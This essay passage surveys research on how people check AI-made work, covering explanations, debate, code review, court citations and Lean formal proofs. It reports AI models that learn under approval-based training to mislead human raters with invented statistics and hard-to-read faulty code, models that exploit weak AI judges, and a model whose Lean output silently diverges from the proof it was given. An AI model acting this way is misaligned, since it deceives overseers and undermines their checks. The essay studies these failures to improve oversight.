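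Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Large mazes take a long time to solve, so tracing a highlighted path saves much more effort in them than in small ones. In a second experiment, when the AI gave the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up") instead, people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.

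In a later experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people more for correct answers, and over-reliance fell. In most of the other experiments, participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, so some of their carelessness was probably reasonable. A clinic has more reason to check because its patients' records are at stake.

Fok and Weld claim more generally that explanations help people with AI do better than either people or AI alone only if the explanations help people verify the AI's answer. They listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them. People with AI did better than either alone in all five of those tasks, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, showing people the AI's answers and confidence without explanations had also been enough.

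The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the experiments' results were already published when they did so. Their claim would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had sorted the experiments. The maze experiments support the claim better, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer while keeping the task the same.

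An explanation can describe exactly how a system reached its answer and still be useless for checking it. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, which praise the special effects and the theme. The highlights seem to support the answer, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. An explanation unrelated to how the system reached its answer can still be useful if people can check it, as with a path through a maze, which is valid or invalid regardless of how the AI found it.

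The clinic could use this distinction. If an AI system says that the patient list is private and describes its security measures, the receptionist can't tell whether the description is true. If it gives her the list's web address and tells her to open it on a computer where nobody has logged in, she can test the claim in a minute. The test can prove that the list is exposed but not that it is private, since strangers may have another way in. The maze path has the opposite limitation, since it can prove that there is a way out but not that there is none.

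Access to sources can also make checking easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers with one of three aids: the full reference document, passages from it picked out by a search tool, or an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, people judged the answers about as well as with the full document, and faster. With the AI's explanation they were also fast, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes. Longer answers could make this worse.

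### Reasoning that the user can read

Many AI systems now display their reasoning, or a summary of it, along with the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who can't solve a problem themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge answers by the AI model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and each correct judgement earned a bonus. The acceptance rates for wrong answers in this table follow from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report:

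| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Full reasoning | 76 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Argument for the answer | 75 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Arguments for and against | 68 per cent | 47 per cent |

Palod and colleagues' results do not clearly support their conclusion that displayed reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. It raised the share of correct judgements from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent, exactly as much as the arguments for and against did. Each figure comes from only 25 people judging eight answers each, so differences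 of a few points could easily be chance. No group did very well, since random guessing would have given 50 per cent.

They also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With the full reasoning, this was 42 per cent, mainly because half the answers were wrong. If only 5 per cent had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, false trust would have been under 4 per cent. A high figure can therefore result from a bad system rather than gullible users.

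People who read a model's reasoning may also stop checking it once they like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's verdict were less likely to notice flaws in the reasoning. Others have trouble following the reasoning. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that it was long, repetitive and full of jumps, and some searched the web to check the steps instead.

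Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people should be actively discouraged from asking AI models to give reasons for their answers. The reasoning a model displays may not reflect how it reached its answer, but phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make it look like a person thinking. In their account, this appearance makes deferring to the model seem possible but is not enough to cause it, and people defer if they also believe that AI is more intelligent or better informed than they are.

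Lack and colleagues base this argument on other people's research and do not test it themselves. It is a good reason not to treat displayed reasoning as a record of what happened inside the model, but a weaker reason to hide the reasoning, because someone who can check a step benefits from seeing it wherever it came from. For example, a doctor who reads that a schedule assumes fifteen minutes for every patient can see the mistake at once. Showing the reasoning is more dangerous when the reader cannot check any of the steps and takes their number and fluency as evidence.

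### Training that rewards approval

Developers often train AI models on human approval by collecting people's ratings of answers, training a second model to predict those ratings, and then training the first model to produce answers that score well. If raters miss certain kinds of mistakes, this may teach the model to make them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

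The researchers used two small models. The first answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained one version of it on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general ratings of chatbot answers. The second model wrote programs, and its training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests.

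Then 35 people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Training the models made people approve of the work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but barely changed how often it was correct.

| Work judged | Wrong work accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
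|---|---|---|
| Answers, trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0 → 65.1 per cent | 42.9 → 58.5 per cent |
| Answers, trained on general ratings | 46.7 → 70.2 per cent | 40.8 → 48.2 per cent |
| Programs | 29.6 → 47.9 per cent | 31.3 → 45.7 per cent |

In the first row, people did worse than chance after the model was trained. They spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they were not putting in less effort. The model had become better at arguing for wrong answers, for example by inventing more believable statistics. The faulty programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

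Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the work was correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem seems to come from rewarding what people approve of rather than from training itself. A receptionist at the clinic who books one appointment and sees it appear is making the same kind of check as the students. Training on the approval of people like her would favour programs that handle one booking well, whether or not they can handle two at once.

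The models were small even for 2024, and people had little time, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Later experiments have used AI judges instead of people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group found that models trained to win debates before a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another group found that debate training reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI's ratings.

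### Judging with the help of other AI systems

If one adviser is persuasive but wrong, a second who argues the opposite side may keep a judge from being misled. Trials with human judges test how well such debates work.

In the best-known trials, judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent after hearing one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and found that human judges' accuracy rose from 60 per cent without help to 88 per cent with a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed with a single adviser more often when the adviser was a stronger model, which made the judges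 less accurate.

Quotations probably explain much of this success, because a judge who sees a real passage from the story can check a claim against it. Results are more mixed when the judge has the same information as the debaters, though many of those experiments used AI judges.

Carro and colleagues ran their own trial with Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, and gave it no hidden text. The human judges were not experts in the topics, which included supersonic airliners and "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which each side had three short turns, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one side and the judges could question it, there was no real change in accuracy, which was 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent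 after.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. A debate that merely confused everyone would also have raised their accuracy towards 50 per cent. The percentages fit 53 of 92 judges being right at the end, and 92 people guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The judges with a single adviser started at about 50 per cent, so confusion would have raised their accuracy less. Combining several judges' votes, with some weighted more than others, gave a more encouraging result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

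Before reading anything, the AI judges did much better than the human judges. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9 per cent of the time, and reading a debate raised this to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this could be due to chance. On these questions, a person would have been right more often by asking either model directly than by judging a debate. Asking directly is sensible for someone who only wants the answer, but not for someone trying to find out whether such models deserve trust.

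Debate has also helped people judge claims they hold strong views about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about Covid-19 reached 70.1 per cent accuracy after debates, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent.

Another approach is to have an AI system criticise the work instead of arguing for an answer. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people who read an AI's criticisms of a summary found about 50 per cent more flaws in it. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that an AI critic caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. These results support Christiano's claim that AI can help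 people find flaws, at least where someone can confirm them, but they do not show how many flaws the people and the AI both missed.

All of these methods will probably work less well as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four games in which weaker systems supervised stronger ones. Debate did best for a given difference in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

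### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers can score people's judgments only if they know the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a measure such as complementarity therefore describes past cases, and that a doctor cannot use it to determine whether to accept the advice in front of her, because she does not yet know the right answer. Ferrario and colleagues suggest treating past results as part of the track record of a person and a system working together. How useful that record is depends on how similar the next case is to the past ones.

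These experiments often bear only a limited resemblance to real work. Most ask people to accept or reject a single answer, whereas a program may have many faults or none. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that AI output can also be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes it unclear what counts as relying on it too much. In many experiments, the AI is also wrong far more often than most people would accept at work. People may check less carefully when they see one mistake in a hundred answers than when they see fifty.

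The trials with hidden stories are a good model of a layman listening to experts, because somebody has the evidence and can show it. They are a poorer model of research that no expert can yet judge, where the debaters may have no text to quote and an honest debater may be unable to find the mistake that would win the argument.

The percentages from these experiments therefore do not apply to such work, but some of the reasons behind them probably do. People will still check more when checking takes little effort, and a one-sided argument will be more convincing when a better arguer makes it. If people miss many mistakes in solutions to exam problems with known answers, there is little reason to expect them to miss fewer in research plans, which have no known answer.

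You can test how well someone checks work, without knowing all its faults, by planting some. Before the clinic uses its new program, an engineer could add ten faults to a copy and see how many the receptionist's tests find. If they find only three, passing her tests means little. Even if they find all ten, they could still miss real faults, which may be harder to find than planted ones.

Wen and colleagues found an extreme example of this when they tried a method that looks for signs of faulty code in a model's internal activity. It detected faults almost perfectly in programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but did hardly better than guessing on the faulty programs that came from training on simple tests. The clinic should therefore also keep a list of the real faults that turn up later, and work out which of its checks would have caught them.

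## Records of AI-made work in everyday use

A clinic can keep a small record of use by listing the faults in its program as they turn up. Software companies, courts and hospitals keep much larger records. The people in these records check AI-made work about as carefully as they normally would, and their mistakes have real consequences.

### More changes, and a smaller share that people read

In June 2025, a software company asked its several hundred engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. It measured progress by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the main version.

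He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median size grew from 35 lines to 61.

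It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, gave increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, and either could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they attribute the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

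They also describe their results as an "upper envelope", meaning that most companies should expect less, though some might do better. This company set no limit on spending for AI tools and had a lot of new code. The estimated gain was 44 per cent in newer code collections but only 12 per cent in those started before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Checking changed as much as writing did:

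| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39 per cent | about 21 per cent |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19 per cent | about 84 per cent |
| Someone merged it | 91 per cent | 85 per cent |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. These figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests a month went without any human review. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they examined more code in total but a much smaller share of it.

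He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Pull requests that undo earlier ones grew more slowly than pull requests overall. Developers fixed bugs more often in the week after an AI-authored change, but they also added features more often, which suggests they were simply busier.

This is reassuring only about faults that people notice quickly, because developers undo a change only after someone finds a problem with it. By having AI systems do most of the checking, the company avoided the choice in Catalini and colleagues' theory between holding work back and releasing it unchecked. The company's records do not show how many of the AI authors' mistakes the AI reviewers caught, so it is unclear whether this checking was adequate.

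Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether AI-made code gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with one. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. In another set of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. One would expect the opposite, since newcomers know the code least.

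### From code to software that people use

A merged change is still some way from a program that helps anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured each stage on the way, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. To estimate what would have happened without AI, they matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The combined effects of three generations of AI tools get smaller at each stage:

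| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Some of the first drop may not be real, because AI systems tend to write long-winded code. The last figure also leaves out the newest tools, agents that work on their own, because they cannot release software. Without those agents, the gap is still large, with 140 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases.

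Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work at each stage. Someone has to review a change, combine it with others and decide that the program is ready. In their model, the output of a stage depends on a, the amount of work arriving from the previous stage, and h, the human effort at this one. If both equal 1 before AI, the standard formula with their estimates is

output = (0.75a⁻³ + 0.25h⁻³)^(−1/3)

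In a model by Demirer and colleagues, output rises by 43 per cent if twice as much work arrives and human effort stays the same. Output can never rise by more than 59 per cent, however much work arrives, and the next stage can gain at most 32 per cent. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they fitted it only to the oldest kind of tool, which suggests code as a developer types. Newer tools did better at the middle stages than the model predicts, probably because they take over some of the work there too.

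The effect gets smaller again between release and use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed about the same, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or users have not had time to find them.

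Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover internal software, so their figures provide little information about programs that people make for themselves. A booking program that one clinic uses every day would never appear in an app store, and neither would the physicist's seed inventory. If AI mostly helps people build programs for their own use, download counts will miss most of the benefit.

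Two business-school programmes, at Wharton and in Chicago, helped pay for the research. It also used internal data from Microsoft, which sells one of the tools, and two of the three economists are paid research consultants at the company. These ties could have biased the research, though its finding that most of the gain disappears before release is not favourable to the tools.

In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and assign more people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. That would raise h in the formula.

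### Invented citations in court

AI systems sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers sometimes cite them without looking them up. Courts keep unusually good records of this failure to check. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out most cases in which this was only alleged.

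Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Charlotin's list held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 per cent of them written that year. A copy of the list from April 2026 shows 1,352. Vaquill (2026), a vendor's blog, reports from the database that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The list has therefore grown by an average of about five decisions a day since the end of 2025. More people may be filing invented citations, but judges and opponents may also be looking harder for them. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, so we can't calculate an error rate from the list.

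Large firms make these mistakes too. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in New York, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with citations that AI had invented. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner had found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell told the judge that its staff had not followed its rules for checking AI output, and that a second review had also missed the errors.

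Checking that a case exists takes a minute or two and requires little legal knowledge. The failure at Sullivan & Cromwell shows that people may skip a check even when it is easy, the stakes are high and their employer requires it. Pfefferkorn says in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. One US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

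The errors came to light because each side in a lawsuit has a reason to read the other's filings closely. A clinic's software has no opposing side to check it. The person most motivated to look for its faults may be someone who wants to steal the patient list and will not report any he finds.

Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to prove. A real case that does not support the argument it is cited for is harder to spot, because someone has to read it and understand the law. The list probably misses more of these errors, although they may do as much harm.

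### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known record of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using an AI system to point out possible growths. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The European Commission and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science funded the research.

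Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4 per cent). This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive without them.

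Critics pointed out that the doctors had also become much busier, and hurried doctors may miss more. The doctors did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. No centre went without AI for comparison.

The results with AI also raise doubts, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined with it, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Such systems have generally raised detection in trials, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed. Lost skill could also explain the result, since the doctor still has to steer the camera, but it would have had to outweigh the AI's help within three months.

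The study is therefore a good reason to monitor how well doctors detect adenomas without AI, but weak evidence that AI made them worse at it. A centre that always has the AI switched on should care more about how many adenomas doctors find with it than without it. Doctors there still need their unaided skill when the system fails or misses a growth.

### Time spent checking and repairing

Companies that sell AI tools usually advertise the time customers save, but customers also spend time checking and correcting the results. The most direct measurements of this time come from recordings of people's screens. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial of sixteen experienced programmers run by METR, a non-profit. Labellers noted when a programmer was waiting for the AI, reading its suggestions or cleaning up its code. Reading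 and cleaning up took about 9 per cent of the programmers' time when they could use AI, and they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Newer tools write much more code at a time, so these figures have probably changed.

Surveys cover more kinds of work but depend on people's own estimates. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots seemed useful and linked their answers to official employment records. On average, users said chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working hours. About 8 per cent of all the workers said chatbots had created new tasks for them, including some who did not use chatbots themselves. Teachers, for example, had begun checking whether pupils used chatbots for their homework. The survey dates from 2023 and 2024, before most people had access to AI agents.

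Companies have paid for surveys with more striking results. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, commissioned a survey of 3,200 employees, published in January 2026. It reported that people spend nearly 40 per cent of the time AI saves them correcting and rewriting its output. In 2025, BetterUp, a coaching company, and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 American office workers about AI-made work that looks finished but is not. Forty per cent had received some in the past month, and they said each piece took nearly two hours to deal with.

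Both companies sell services that might help with the problems they describe, and respondents may misjudge their own time, as METR's programmers did. The second survey does identify lost time that others miss, because the person who saves time by using AI may not be the one who repairs the result. A manager who asks only the sender how long a report took will overestimate the time saved.

### Errors that nobody recorded

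All these records omit mistakes that nobody found, but two independent checks can help to estimate how many there are. Suppose one engineer finds 12 faults in the clinic's program and another finds 10, including 6 of the first engineer's 12. The second engineer caught half of the faults that the first one found. If she also caught half of all the faults, her 10 are half of the total, so there are 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain.

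The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, because both engineers will then find the same easy ones. Two AI reviewers that miss the same faults would also make the estimate too low. A human reviewer working on a random sample would give a better estimate, provided she did not see the AI's comments first.

The records also do not show what people would have done without AI. Lawyers got citations wrong before chatbots existed, and Sullivan & Cromwell said that some of the errors in its filing were probably human ones. Charlotin's list also includes many people who represented themselves in court. Some might otherwise have written a worse filing, or none. A list of court decisions does not show whether a filing with some false citations was better for them than nothing.

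### Making work cheaper to check

If people check too little because checking takes too long, one remedy is to make the product quicker to check. Research papers need this as much as programs do. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated systems can now produce a paper for as little as 15 dollars, and that one such system wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Kong and colleagues conclude that AI can often produce plausible research faster than it can establish that the research is correct.

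Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that the effort of writing a paper used to keep out some of the worst work. Now that a plausible paper takes little effort to produce, reviewers receive more papers, and each one still takes about as long to check. Some reviewers now use AI too, and Ma cites a report that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews for a major AI conference.

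Ma thinks that ordinary prose makes papers hard to check. Authors know which evidence supports which claim, but they spread both over many pages, so each reader has to reconstruct the connections. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram of the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with links showing, for example, that one item supports or contradicts another. The idea comes from mathematics, where people already break long theorems into small steps that different volunteers can turn into formal proofs.

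A reader could then check one link without reading the whole paper. If she found a false assumption, she could follow the links to the conclusions that depended on it. The clinic could ask the maker of its software for something similar. The maker would put the supporting test and its assumptions next to the claim that only staff can see the patient list.

The author does the work of drawing up a blueprint, while other people get most of the benefit. If a blueprint takes the author four extra hours and saves each checker one hour, it saves time overall only if more than four people check the paper. Journals might therefore start by requiring blueprints for results that many people will use, such as the evidence for a new drug.

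Ma acknowledges that outside mathematics, a blueprint cannot prove that a claim is true. An AI system could presumably also produce a tidy blueprint for a bad paper, with links that look right but are wrong. Ma has built a prototype, and researchers could test whether blueprints help by planting mistakes in a set of papers and giving reviewers the same amount of time with or without a blueprint. Blueprints would be worth having if reviewers found more of the mistakes with them, including mistakes in the links.

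## Cases in which people relied on work nobody had fully read

Mathematicians began writing formal proofs partly because some proofs had grown too long to read. Programmers and biologists now use work that nobody has read or could follow in full. In each case, people checked something narrower than the whole work.

### Colouring maps

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They argued that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. But if it contained any of them, they could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend that colouring to the original, so no map needs five. A computer took more than 1,000 hours to rule out the arrangements.

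Mathematicians could read the program and the hand-written argument that the list was complete, but nobody could follow every step the computer took. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof is something mathematicians can survey, and that nobody had surveyed this one. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" was the same kind of step, but with better evidence behind it, because people know a good deal about how reliable computers are. He concluded that mathematicians now believed a theorem partly on experimental grounds.

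Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability lets people check a proof but is not part of what makes it a proof. Teller seems right about the word "proof", but Tymoczko's practical point still holds. Mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on a machine, and they needed evidence about the machine.

The mistakes people later found were in the part done by hand. Ulrich Schmidt went through about 40 per cent of the argument that the list was complete and reported a significant error in 1981. Appel and Haken corrected it and several others in a 1989 book. Four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in 1997, with 633 arrangements, but it also needed a computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof with a program called Coq, which checked the whole argument, including the part that people had got wrong.

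### Stacking oranges

Kepler guessed in 1611 that equal balls cannot be packed more tightly than grocers stack oranges, in pyramids that fill about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data, and required a computer to solve around 100,000 optimisation problems.

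The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. They ran a seminar on it and checked many of its claims, sometimes spending weeks on one. All the claims they checked were correct. After about four years they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations. The editor wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

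The referees had in effect spot-checked a very long proof, so they could easily have missed a wrong inequality, and a single one might have invalidated the proof. Their figure of 99 per cent was also a judgement rather than a calculation.

Hales had meanwhile begun a formal proof, which he and 21 colleagues published in 2017 after more than a decade of work. They found and repaired errors in the original text, so the referees had been right to believe the theorem without certifying the proof.

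### How a proof checker works

OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 came with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. After someone writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean, software expands the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

A person or an AI system can find the proof by any method, because only the kernel's check of it has to be correct. A project listed on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, accepts proofs from AI agents and rechecks every contribution with the kernel. Its makers claim that even a hostile agent could not poison the library. This seems right for invalid proofs, but a hostile agent could still contribute a valid proof of a statement with a misleading name.

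The kernel cannot check whether a statement matches what people meant. Suppose the clinic wants a proof that its appointments never overlap. A programmer defines the gap between two appointments as the start of the later one minus the end of the earlier one, in minutes, and proves that the gap is never less than zero. In Lean, subtraction of whole numbers that cannot be negative stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If the programmer used those numbers, the theorem would be true of any two appointments, including two that overlap by half an hour. The kernel would accept the proof, but it would not show whether the clinic's appointments overlap.

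Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof contains no extra assumptions and no "sorry", the word that tells Lean to leave a gap. As with the matrix-multiplication result, this is usually far less work than reading the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on the company noze's blog, reports that a person can check the translation by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

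In February, OpenAI published its attempts at ten other research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff took responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments an AI system had generated. Koskinen worried that nobody could responsibly do this for the work of a system nobody understands. A formal proof makes it much easier, because people can answer for the proof without knowing how the system found it.

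### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that a smooth flow can blow up. About 10,000 AI agents found a proof roughly 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

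In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook (2026) guesses that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, or about 66 working years. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. He also compares people's working hours with a computer system's elapsed running time, so the real saving is uncertain, though probably enormous. Hales's team needed more than a decade to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

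Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result on the day it was announced. Two weeks later, the mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans".

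The paper and the Lean proof also differed. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use a school-level example to explain how this can happen. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, while the expression equals 1. When they asked the model to turn this proof into Lean, it produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so anyone who took the Lean proof as evidence for the written one would have been misled.

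Bastounis and colleagues then compared two passages of the Navier–Stokes paper with the matching Lean code. In one, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives than the result has, but the Lean code uses five, so it proves a weaker bound than the paper claims. In the other, both the bound and the proof method differ. They do not say that the paper is wrong. They found the differences partly by asking GPT-6 Astra to look for them, and describe checking them by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

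According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the code therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But the code does not prove the paper's four-derivative bound, so the mismatch does matter to a mathematician who wants to use that bound in other work.

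Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and conclude that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem. But this result covers all possible texts, so people and AI systems may still be able to translate a particular paper well, especially if its authors write less ambiguously.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether the official problem was the right one. The institute's wording lets an outside force act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a contrived one. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago says that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem, without a force, is not. Three other mathematicians have since posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. The official wording was enough for awarding the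 prize, but experts had treated it as standing for a question about how fluids behave on their own. They could not have learned from a proof checker that the official problem could be solved without answering that question.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, and special cases of another 27 per cent. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

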